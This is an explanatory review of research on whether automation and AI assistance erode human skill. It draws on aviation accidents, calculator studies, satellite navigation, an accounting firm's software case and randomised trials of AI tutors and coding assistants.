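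Asiana flight 214 crashed at San Francisco in July 2013, although nothing on the aircraft had broken. The Boeing 777 was approaching in clear weather, but the radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service. The pilot flying was an experienced captain still training on the 777. He was too high, and he selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb. He then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust back to idle, not realising that this combination stopped the automatic throttle from controlling the speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit reacted in time as the speed fell more than 30 knots below the target. The aircraft struck the sea wall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

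The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2014) blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent, unintentionally switching off the speed control, failing to watch the speed and breaking off the landing too late. The contributing causes it listed included the complexity of the automatic systems, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had explained poorly, and inadequate training in visual approaches. The investigators noted that the airline encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible. They thought more hand-flying might have helped this pilot notice the falling speed and add power.

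Asiana 214 gives some support to the argument that pilots lose skill without practice, but it is at least as good an example of complacency. The crew expected the automation to hold the speed and stopped checking that it did, and even a pilot with plenty of recent practice won't correct a falling speed if he isn't watching it.

Investigators blamed manual skill more directly in a smaller accident that Ebbatson describes. The crew of an Airbus A321 chose to fly by hand into East Midlands airport in England, in fairly good weather. They drifted slightly too high and had room to correct this, but the pilot could not steady the approach. The aircraft arrived too slowly and struck its tail on the runway. The investigators called his manual flying inadequate, which could mean that he had lost the skill or that he had never had enough of it. The accident also shows that practising by hand carries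 a risk, because the autopilot would probably have landed the aircraft without trouble.

### Safer flights, rustier pilots

Flying nevertheless became far safer while it was being automated. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra put the risk of being killed on a commercial flight at one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, about a 39th of the earlier risk. Automation deserves some of the credit, along with better engines, collision warnings and crew training. Macnamara and colleagues, citing the American aviation regulator, say that autopilots made long flights safer by sparing pilots the fatigue of constant attention.

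These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that automation has made flying more dangerous overall, but pilots could still be losing skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots of older aircraft had to rescue one flight in 1,000 and failed 1% of the time, which makes one crash in 100,000 flights. Automation then cuts the number of rescues to one flight in 100,000, but pilots are so out of practice that they fail 20% of the time. Crashes fall to one in 500,000 flights, so flying is five times safer even though each pilot is 20 times more likely to fail when a rescue is needed.

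If those pilots had kept their old skill, there would be only one crash in 10 million flights. Lost skill would therefore cause 19 of every 20 remaining crashes, even though the accident rate was the lowest in history. How much an airline should spend on preventing these crashes depends on the expense and risks of practice, including the occasional tail strike.

### What accident reports leave out

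Accident reports show how a failure unfolds. Investigators use flight recorders to trace what the crew did second by second, and training records to learn what the airline had taught them. One such report is enough to show that pilots cannot always take over. Accident reports cannot show how often pilots fail, however, because successful takeovers seldom get a full investigation.

Before flight 447, other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings at cruising height and kept control. The crash alone therefore does not show that modern pilots are helpless without their instruments, though it does show that the fault was more serious than the earlier incidents might suggest.

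Blame may also be recorded unevenly. Bainbridge thought that designers' mistakes were a major source of operating problems, but people who had collected figures on them were reluctant to publish. She also noted that some types of error may be reported more readily than others. A flight recorder captures a pilot's last control movements but not a poor decision about a warning system, which may have been made years earlier in a design office.

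Researchers then select from the accident reports that exist. Sikora, Hanusch and Hari studied whether better teamwork could help crews facing a loss of control, using three accident reports they had chosen by discussion among themselves. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where Bainbridge's ironies persist. Case studies chosen in these ways can illustrate a problem well, but they are weak evidence of how common it is.

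Recordings of ordinary flights would be a better guide. Ebbatson developed his measures partly so that airlines could apply them to the flight data they already collect. An airline could then follow the same pilots for years and see whether their hand-flying gets worse, without waiting for an accident.

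## Calculators, satellite navigation and accounting software

Airline pilots have to pass regular licence checks, but drivers don't have to show that they can still find their way without satellite navigation. Knowledge about the effects of everyday tools therefore depends on which ones researchers happened to study. Education researchers tested calculators early and often because many people feared that children would never learn arithmetic. Researchers have studied navigation and search engines less. The most detailed account of a lost office skill comes from researchers who came across the case by accident, after an accounting firm had switched off the software its staff relied on.

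### Calculators in the classroom

*Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (1986), a meta-analysis by Hembree and Dessart, put the results of 79 studies on a common scale and averaged them. Average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally got better at working with pencil and paper. The exception was the American fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills.

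*Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) updated this work with 53 studies from 1984 to 2000. In tests that allowed calculators, pupils of every age and ability did better. In tests that did not, weaker pupils of all ages and average high-school pupils improved, while strong pupils and average pupils up to the eighth grade neither gained nor lost. Problem solving improved in all grades.

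Ellington's average for the younger pupils does not rule out the harm that Hembree and Dessart saw in the fourth grade, since gains in the other eight years could offset a loss in that one. But the general fear that calculators would stop children learning arithmetic did not come true in these classrooms.

Calculators were unlikely to weaken arithmetic skills in these studies, because the classes added them to traditional teaching and the children still learned to add and multiply by hand. We cannot infer from the results what would happen to a child who got a calculator instead of those lessons.

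The order of learning seems to matter too. Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008) reports research by the psychologist Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz on calculators in elementary school. Rittle-Johnson concluded that children should first learn to work out answers on their own, and that calculators are fine after that, even for basic multiplication facts.

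In a 2018 review of mathematics teaching, quoted in Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice*, Jeremy Hodgen and colleagues advise against daily calculator use in primary school and favour freer access in secondary school. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching*, older pupils need frequent access so that they can decide when to use a calculator. Hodgen and colleagues also found that when teachers combine calculators with mental and other methods, pupils get better at arithmetic without a calculator and tend to use calculators less. They rated the strength of this evidence as high.

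This evidence is reassuring about never-skilling but has almost no bearing on decay. Ellington found too little data on whether pupils retained their skills to reach a statistically significant result, and too little on whether they could transfer them to new settings to analyse at all. Many adults probably can't do long division, and few of them need to, but none of the researchers followed pupils into middle age to see whether they still could.

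A calculator also leaves much of the work to its user. A pupil solving a word problem still has to decide what to divide by what, and she can spend the time saved on the division making that decision. This may be why problem solving improved. An AI tutor can make the decision for her too, so the calculator results do not carry over to AI tutors in school mathematics, which need their own trials.

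### Satellite navigation and search engines

A driver who follows spoken directions through a town for years may never learn the town. He may also become worse at learning new places in general, which would be a much more serious loss. Dahmani and Bohbot investigated this possibility in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020). They asked 50 regular drivers how much they had used satellite navigation over their lives, then tested their spatial memory in virtual environments that they had to navigate on their own. The heavier users did worse. Three years later, the researchers retested 13 of the drivers, and those who had used satellite navigation most in the meantime had declined most steeply.

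The follow-up is the better evidence because it measured the same people twice. But it included only 13 people, so if two or three of them did unusually badly on the day, that could create or hide the pattern.

The direction of cause is also hard to settle, since people who get lost easily have more reason to use navigation. Dahmani and Bohbot replied that their heavy users had not turned to it because they thought they had a poor sense of direction. This is some evidence against that explanation, but people can misjudge their own sense of direction. A later meta-analysis by Miola and colleagues, *GPS use and navigation ability* (2024), also casts some doubt on the reply, because people who used navigation more tended to report a poorer sense of direction and to know their surroundings less well. Those correlations would appear whether navigation weakens people's abilities or people with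 weak abilities rely on navigation. A proper test would take navigation away from a random half of a large group of drivers for a year or more, and few drivers would probably agree to that.

The best-known study of search engines is *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner. In one experiment, people typed trivia into a computer, and those who expected the computer to save it remembered less of it later than those who expected it to be erased. In another, people often remembered which folder a fact was saved in better than the fact itself.

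Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. Camerer and colleagues (2018), who repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, chose a different experiment from the same paper and could not reproduce its finding that hard questions make people think of computers. Schooler and Storm (2021) did find that people remember saved information less well, but only when they believe the saving is reliable.

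Even if the effect is real, it is cognitive offloading rather than skill decay. Someone who doesn't memorise a fact because she can look it up has probably lost only that fact, not her ability to remember. Offloading is sensible as long as the file is still there.

### The firm that switched its software off

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes accountants at a northern European firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which the researchers call AccComp. The researchers went there in 2016 to ask how accountants felt about automation in general. They were surprised when three experienced accountants said they were struggling with a task they had previously left to software.

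The task was accounting for fixed assets, such as the buildings, machinery and cars that a company uses for years. A company spreads the cost of each asset over its life, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. In AccComp's country, the charge in the accounts can differ from the charge for tax. Suppose a machine depreciates by €10,000 a year in the accounts and €20,000 a year for tax. After three years the two records differ by €30,000, and the source of the mismatch is hard to find unless someone has kept track of it. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

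From 2008, a program the researchers call FAMSyst did nearly all of this work. The accountants entered the price of each asset and chose a method of depreciation. FAMSyst calculated the charges, allocated the differences and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. Its makers updated it when the law changed, and it also supplied answers to questions the tax office might ask.

On paper, AccComp had precautions against losing the skill. Users could press a key to see an explanation of how FAMSyst had treated an item, and the software's makers offered training. AccComp also appointed one accountant as the "key user", who attended outside courses and passed on the rules to colleagues.

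The accountants seldom opened the explanations, because the results were right anyway. Amy (all names are pseudonyms) recalled tuning out during internal training because the software already covered everything. The accountants sent reports to the tax office without examining them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. When the tax office asked about something, Mary copied FAMSyst's explanation into her reply without thinking much about it. Sue, who had 15 years at the firm, saw no danger "because [FAMSyst] worked".

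The managers noticed nothing either. They required only the key user to attend outside training and never assessed anyone else's skill. The work took less time and the once-routine queries from the tax office had almost stopped, so things were going well by every measure the managers had. The imaginary tax preparer whose machine got 2% of returns wrong was losing money on errors she missed. But FAMSyst made hardly any errors, so for seven years the accountants' failure to check it seems to have cost the firm very little.

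In 2015 senior managers decided to move the firm's accounting onto one system and dropped FAMSyst. They did not realise how much it did or how heavily the accountants relied on it. The replacement had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The key user, unhappy with the decision, left soon afterwards, taking much of the remaining expertise.

Some months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences, because FAMSyst had always done it. Amy said they hadn't really known it needed doing. One client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures at all. The firm had to call in consultants from FAMSyst's maker, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct reports. One of the accountants said the firm would have faced sanctions without that help.

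Carol, who ran the unit and knew the work well, once asked an accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from. The accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report.

The staff asked for the automation back, but managers replied that the ability should belong to the accountants, not a computer system. The accountants relearned the work by studying the law and the FAMSyst manual, and by reconstructing the program's reasoning from old client files that they could still open. The firm ran workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write their own manuals. By mid-2017 their skill was clearly improving. The firm then tried to automate some of the more repetitive work again, this time with the know-how spread across the team.

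### How the loss feeds itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with a feedback loop. People can make a burdensome task easier by paying attention to it and getting better at it, which is slow, or by handing it to a machine, which helps at once. Handing it over makes them complacent, so they no longer follow what the machine does, keep their knowledge up to date or check the results. As their skill falls, the task becomes harder to do by hand than before, which gives them more reason to leave it to the machine.

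A second loop involves management. Automation improves the firm's results, which makes managers complacent, so they do not insist on training. The accountants then have even less reason to pay attention. In this model each person responds to what he or she can see, and nobody has to be lazy or foolish.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues adapt the model from a pattern described by the management writer Peter Senge, and illustrate it with someone who treats tiredness with coffee instead of sleep. The comparison is a little unfair, because coffee does not remove the need for sleep, whereas FAMSyst did the accounts, with fewer errors than people had made by hand. It was a poor substitute for skill only because the accountants remained responsible for the work and the firm could lose the program.

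Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that FAMSyst's explanations could have taught the accountants a great deal, but knowing that an explanation was always available also made it easier not to read one. They compare this with the search-engine experiments, in which knowing where to find something takes the place of knowing it. This part of their model bears on proposals to make AI explain itself.

The evidence for this is 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss themselves. Nobody tested the accountants before FAMSyst, during its use or after its removal, so the evidence of their decline is what people remembered, sometimes years later. Four practitioners at two other firms saw the model and found it convincing and relevant to their own work. Their response suggests that the model describes a familiar worry, but it does not test whether the loops operate as drawn.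 Because the study covers only one firm, which was in trouble, it cannot show how many other FAMSyst users kept their skill.

The researchers also use "skill erosion" for two kinds of loss. Sue and the team leader, John, knew the work well before FAMSyst arrived, so their trouble looks like skill decay. Amy and Mary joined around the time it arrived and never learned the finer points, which is never-skilling. A refresher course might have been enough for Sue, but Amy and Mary needed to learn parts of the work for the first time.

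The case shows most clearly that people could not replace the machine when they had to. It is weaker evidence that people lose control for good. AccComp's managers removed a system after seven years, regretted how they had done it and rebuilt the skill within a couple of years. They were lucky that FAMSyst's maker still employed people who understood the work. The firm's fallback capacity had moved to this supplier, which could have charged a great deal for it.

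It isn't clear that buying FAMSyst was a mistake. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still thought the software highly beneficial and blamed complacency for catching his team off guard. Nobody has compared the labour saved over seven years with the money spent on consultants and retraining and the damage to clients' trust. Keeping everyone in practice would also have cost the firm money every year.

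### Why calculators did less harm

Pupils learned arithmetic by hand before or alongside the calculator, whereas two of the four accountants had never fully learned their task. But early teaching cannot fully explain the difference, since Sue had learned her task thoroughly and still lost her command of it. Early teaching seems to protect beginners from never-skilling, but may do less for an expert after seven years without practice. The calculator studies measured retention too rarely to rule this out.

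Testing probably mattered more. A school that sets an exam without calculators finds out which pupils cannot multiply while there is still time to teach them. Similarly, AccComp could have had each accountant prepare one client's report by hand once a year and compared it with FAMSyst's. Instead, it first saw how they performed unaided after the system was removed, when they were working for real clients and the tax office could find their mistakes. Drivers also have to manage unaided whenever a phone battery dies, but most of them risk only arriving late, while the party in the Arctic blizzard faced a more serious danger.

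The tools also differ in how easily people can lose them. Calculators are cheap and interchangeable, so depending on one carries little risk. FAMSyst was a single specialised product, and managers who did not do the work could withdraw it for reasons unrelated to fixed assets. The accountants behaved as though they would always have it. Keeping it would have spared them the crisis of 2015, but they would still have been signing off reports they could not check.

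## Randomised trials: performance after AI help is withdrawn

AccComp learned what its accountants could do alone only when it took their software away. Researchers now deliberately run a similar test with AI assistants. They randomly assign some people to practise a task with AI, then withdraw it and test everyone unaided, which is roughly the experiment that Macnamara and colleagues outlined for never-skilling. Random assignment avoids a problem in the research on satellite navigation, where people with weak abilities may have relied on the tool more in the first place.

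Usually both groups are learning, and a lower score in the AI group means that its members learned less, not that they got worse. The result also depends on what the other group had instead of AI, which might be a textbook, a human tutor or nothing.

### A chatbot in maths lessons

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an often-cited trial of nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic the class had already covered, such as combinatorics. The pupils then practised on set problems and sat a closed-book exam with very similar ones. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the set-up in detail.

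The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. Some pupils had only their textbook and notes. Others had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered much as ordinary ChatGPT would. The rest had a tutor built on the same model, which was instructed to give step-by-step hints without revealing the answer. Teachers had supplied the tutor with the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

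| Way of practising | Practice score (out of 100) | Unaided exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Open chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Pupils with the open chatbot did 48% better in practice than those with books, but 17% worse in the exam. They lost 5.4 marks out of 100, though given sampling error the true loss could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 marks. Pupils with the guided tutor did 127% better in practice than those with books and about the same in the exam. These estimates are adjusted for pupils' earlier grades.

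Bastani and colleagues conclude that the open chatbot harmed pupils' exam results mainly because pupils relied on it instead of working through the problems. The researchers also tested whether it had taught pupils mistakes, since it was right only 51% of the time when asked their most common question, "What is the answer?" They checked whether pupils did especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot tended to get wrong. Its errors lowered practice scores a great deal but explained little of the loss in the exam.

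The guided tutor prevented the loss, but pupils who had more than doubled their practice marks with it did no better once it was withdrawn than those who had worked from a book. The trial can't show which feature made it safer, because the tutor both withheld answers from pupils and had the correct answers itself. The analysis of errors suggests that withholding answers mattered more.

Pupils with the open chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the guided tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they would have without it. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, even high achievers were too optimistic. Left to themselves, pupils who overestimate their learning would have no reason to change how they practise.

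### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, applied the same design to a tutorial resembling the workplace. They recruited 52 software developers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write a correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

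The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. The paper gives the gap as 17%. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, gives average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the hand coders in its summary, but its chart shows about 65% for the hand coders. The chart seems more accurate because it fits the 15-point gap.

The developers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The developers who coded by hand learned more, but four of the 26 ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished both.

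The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. Participants who coded by hand had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which may be how they learned to recognise them. Shen and Tamkin chose the questions to cover the skills a person needs to check AI-written code, so this result is also relevant to oversight, though it doesn't show how well either group would have reviewed an AI's work on a real project.

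Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience. Those who coded by hand scored higher on average at every level of experience, though the least experienced group had only four people. Experienced workers, like beginners, can apparently fail to learn a new skill when they use AI, even if they lose none of their old ones.

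In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after a stern warning. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and watched screen recordings to make sure nobody in that group used AI. Other trials may have the same problem if researchers cannot watch participants, and cheating during practice would make the two groups more alike and hide part of any harm.

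### Fractions, reading and giving up

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, April 2026) reported three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it every solution in advance, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The session took about 13 minutes. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers used skipping to measure how readily they gave up.

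| Experiment | Solved after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The result in the first row overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with AI could pass this screen without knowing how to do fractions. They dropped 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the control group lost more of its weakest members. When they repeated the experiment, they screened everyone on easy problems before the AI was available, and the gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The gap in skip rates also shrank and could be due to chance.

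The repeat experiment still showed a loss, as did one on reading, but it is less clear what people had lost. These adults had been taught fractions at school and would not have forgotten them in ten minutes with a chatbot. They had missed some practice, and some may have stopped trying. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels like more effort. Their participants also had little reason to try, since their pay did not depend on correct answers. Lack of incentive fits the Turkish pupils less well, because the exam counted towards their grades.

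A similar trial in August 2026 found no clear harm. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, gave fraction problems to 704 adults in Britain. The AI assistant offered guidance on how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only when someone asked for it. People who had practised with it solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 65% for those who had practised alone.

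That small difference may be chance, but it doesn't show that the assistant was harmless. The groups were small, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 11 percentage points to a gain of about 5, a range that includes the 6-point loss in Liu's repeat. Maier and colleagues suspect their result differed from Liu's because their participants had to ask the assistant for answers. Fewer than 40% of their participants with the plain assistant ever requested a complete answer, whereas 61% of Liu's said they had used the AI mainly to get answers.

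### Asking for answers or for explanations

In nearly every trial that recorded what people asked the AI, those who asked for answers did worse afterwards. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings from their trial and sorted 24 of the developers by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
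| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups had two to seven people each, so the exact scores mean little. Still, the developers who asked only about concepts did about as well as those who had no AI. Those who kept asking the assistant to fix their code were the slowest and knew the least, so taking longer did not always mean learning more.

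All such comparisons have a weakness, because access to AI was assigned at random but people chose how to use it. In Liu's repeat experiment, people who had the assistant and ignored it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Avoiding AI can't explain the difference, because the control group had no AI either. The people who ignored it must have been better at fractions, or more motivated, to begin with.

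The same sorting may partly explain the poor results of people who asked for answers, who solved 65%. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups before the AI appeared, but they tested this with only three easy problems. People who asked for answers also fell 11 points below their own earlier score, while the control group hardly changed. That is better evidence against this explanation, but the final problems were harder, and people with a shaky grasp of fractions could have managed the easy ones and then struggled.

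Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI, and varied what it cost to ask for help. People asked more often when help cost less. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, and those who reasoned more on their own gained more ability. With everyone's results from before the AI, Wu and colleagues could estimate how much each person's ability had changed. But people still chose whether to ask, and someone who is tired or bored may both ask for help and learn little.

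They also found that people did worse without AI than their results with it predicted. An employer who judges trainees by their AI-assisted work would likewise overestimate how well they can work without it.

*Beyond Access* (2026) reports an even larger difference among statistics students. Those who used AI in a guided way scored about 23 points higher on a quiz taken without help than students who did not use it. The researchers grouped students by what they actually did, so diligence could explain much of the gap. The advantage on the final exam was about 14 points and could have been due to chance.

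To find out whether asking for fewer answers helps, researchers have to randomly assign people to interventions that change how they use AI. Maier and colleagues added two such interventions to their assistant. Some people received feedback between problems on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no AI or only general guidance, but 1 point if they had asked for the full solution.

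The feedback cut requests for full answers. People who received it solved about 65% of the test problems, the same level as people who had practised alone, compared with about 60% for those who had the assistant without feedback. The evidence that feedback improved scores is only just strong enough to count. The points made people use the assistant less but did not improve their scores. Using AI less is evidently not enough if people give up the useful hints along with the answers.

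### Essay writing and brain activity

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) attracted the most alarming headlines, but it is weaker evidence than any of the larger trials. In three groups, 54 people wrote essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or neither, while researchers recorded the electrical activity of their brains over three sessions. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, meaning that activity in different brain regions was less closely linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays. PPC Land's *Study reveals concerning cognitive effects of using ChatGPT for essay writing* reports that 83% of the ChatGPT group could not accurately quote what they had just written, compared with 11% in each of the other groups.

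None of this shows that people lost skill. People who let a machine choose their words will naturally remember fewer of them, and their brains will be less active because they have less to do.

The fourth session comes closer to testing performance after AI help is withdrawn. Eighteen people returned and swapped conditions, with former ChatGPT users writing alone and people who had written alone using ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret this as a lack of engagement, but connectivity doesn't measure how well people write. The session also had no comparison group that had written unaided in all four sessions.

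In *Comment on*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) objected to the paper's small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in its reported results. They also thought the work would be hard to reproduce. Kosmyna has been more careful than many people who cite her. She told Scientific American, in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that the study did not find "dumbness in the brain" and could not show whether habitual use changes how people think.

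Her paper calls the harm "cognitive debt", a phrase now used more widely than the paper's evidence supports. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that writers on programming also use it for a different problem, a team's fading shared understanding of its own software.

### Trials in which people learned more

In other trials, AI helped people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a trial in which 274 people worked on mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's hints and by 1.85% without help. They rose slightly more with ChatGPT's hints than with the tutors' hints, but that difference could be due to chance.

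This result is compatible with the Turkish one. Bastani's control group had a textbook, notes and a teacher who had just solved an example on the board, so an AI had to improve on a decent lesson, which is much harder than improving on no help at all. The hints also added to what learners had, whereas the open chatbot let them skip the work.

Good teaching is a more demanding comparison. Maier and colleagues cite a trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025) in which students learned more from an AI tutor than from active learning in class, where they work on problems instead of listening to a lecture. The researchers had instructed the tutor to follow good teaching practice.

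The largest gain came from reversing the usual roles, so that people did the work and the AI judged their attempts and coached them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding with empathy. They did all the communicating themselves, so using the AI didn't reduce their practice. They improved by 0.98 of a standard deviation on most of the measures, enough to lift an average performer above about five in six of the others.

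A well-designed tutor does not always help, however. The review *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) mentions the tutoring system Ruffle&Riley, which students found more engaging than reading but which taught them no more in the short term. Pupils with long-term access to Khanmigo, an AI tutor for schools, did not automatically use it for real tutoring. Volunteers in a short trial have little to do with a tutor except learn from it, while a pupil at home may just want to finish the homework.

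Many other trials found neither a gain nor a loss once the AI was withdrawn. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) surveys trials of AI feedback and describes one in which almost all the benefits disappeared when the feedback stopped, leaving no significant difference between the groups. Shen and Tamkin cite similar results from office work. People wrote better performance reviews and emails with AI, but their writing was no better afterwards. Consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but not after it was taken away, which led the researchers to compare the AI to an "exoskeleton". Maier and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of coding studies that found higher productivity during AI use but no significant effect on learning.

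These consultants did not lose any skill they had before, but a manager who sees them produce a good analysis may believe they have learned to do it themselves.

There is little evidence that gains last. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* finds far less evidence of lasting learning than of good immediate results, and cites work by Oreopoulos and colleagues in which immediate success and later retention did not go together. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes one of the few trials with a later test. The researchers gave 131 students preparing for bar examinations an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot instructed to act as a tutor, or a structured scenario, and retested only 18 from each group about four weeks later. Since every group used AI, the trial can show which kind of AI is best for learning law, but not whether any of them is better than studying without AI.

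### How far the results reach

The researchers mostly measured what people had failed to learn in a session of ten to ninety minutes, using a test given immediately afterwards. The trials therefore do not prove that years of AI use will make experts incompetent, though people often cite them as proof. Bastani and colleagues spread their sessions over a term, but each exam covered what pupils had practised that day. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. They do cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) that found a lasting loss of knowledge among undergraduates after coursework with ChatGPT, so the harm probably does not always disappear by the next day.

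The trials therefore provide evidence that never-skilling occurs under particular conditions, but almost no evidence about skill decay, because none of the researchers followed experienced workers through a long period with AI. The Polish colonoscopy study did follow experts for months, but it did not randomly assign access to the AI.

The AI models in these trials are also old. The Turkish pupils used GPT-4, the developers GPT-4o and Liu's participants GPT-5. Even GPT-5 was more than a year old by October 2026 and no longer OpenAI's strongest model. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT, but it compared only the older versions, 3.5 and 4.

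More capable models would probably not have changed the experiments with fractions and Trio much, because Liu's assistant already had all the answers and GPT-4o could write both of the developers' programs. In the Turkish classes, a chatbot that was always right would have raised the practice marks and given pupils even less reason to work anything out. The bigger difference with newer tools is how much they do without being asked. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents that write code on their own, because composing a question at least makes a person think about the problem. This is a reasonable guess, but their trial did not test it.

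These trials also didn't test whether people recover with practice. Kosmyna's former ChatGPT users wrote alone for only one session, and Liu's participants were given only three problems without AI. If people catch up after an hour of ordinary practice, the harm is small, and a school could correct it before the end of term. If they stay behind, or avoid the subject because it now feels hard, the losses could add up over the years, as Liu and colleagues fear. Bastani and colleagues could have started to test this by permanently removing the chatbot, giving all the classes the same homework for a week and setting a second exam.

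## AI in daily work: performance records and workers' reports

To find out whether experts lose skill, researchers need people who have worked with AI for months and records of how well those people performed before they used it. Few workplaces keep such records, but clinics that perform colonoscopies do because they routinely count what their doctors find.

### The Polish endoscopists

The most discussed evidence that working with AI makes experts worse is a Polish study of colonoscopy specialists, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It used a standard measure, the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more bowel cancer, but the measure is fairly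 crude. A doctor who finds one adenoma and misses three scores the same as a doctor who finds all four, and the rate depends heavily on who the patients are. In this study it was 36% among patients aged 60 or over and 15% among younger ones.

Four Polish centres installed the AI system in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. It switched on or off depending on the date, so the doctors could not choose when to use it. Budzyń and colleagues excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. They then compared examinations from the three months or so before it arrived with examinations done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

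| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived (795) | After AI arrived (648) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma or cancer found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancer found | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, though the true fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 points because of sampling error. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four of the doctors improved.

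This is close to the test for skill decay, since it compares the same people's unaided performance before and after. But it lacks a group of doctors who carried on without AI, so anything else that changed around the end of 2021 could also explain the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, counting those done with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first.

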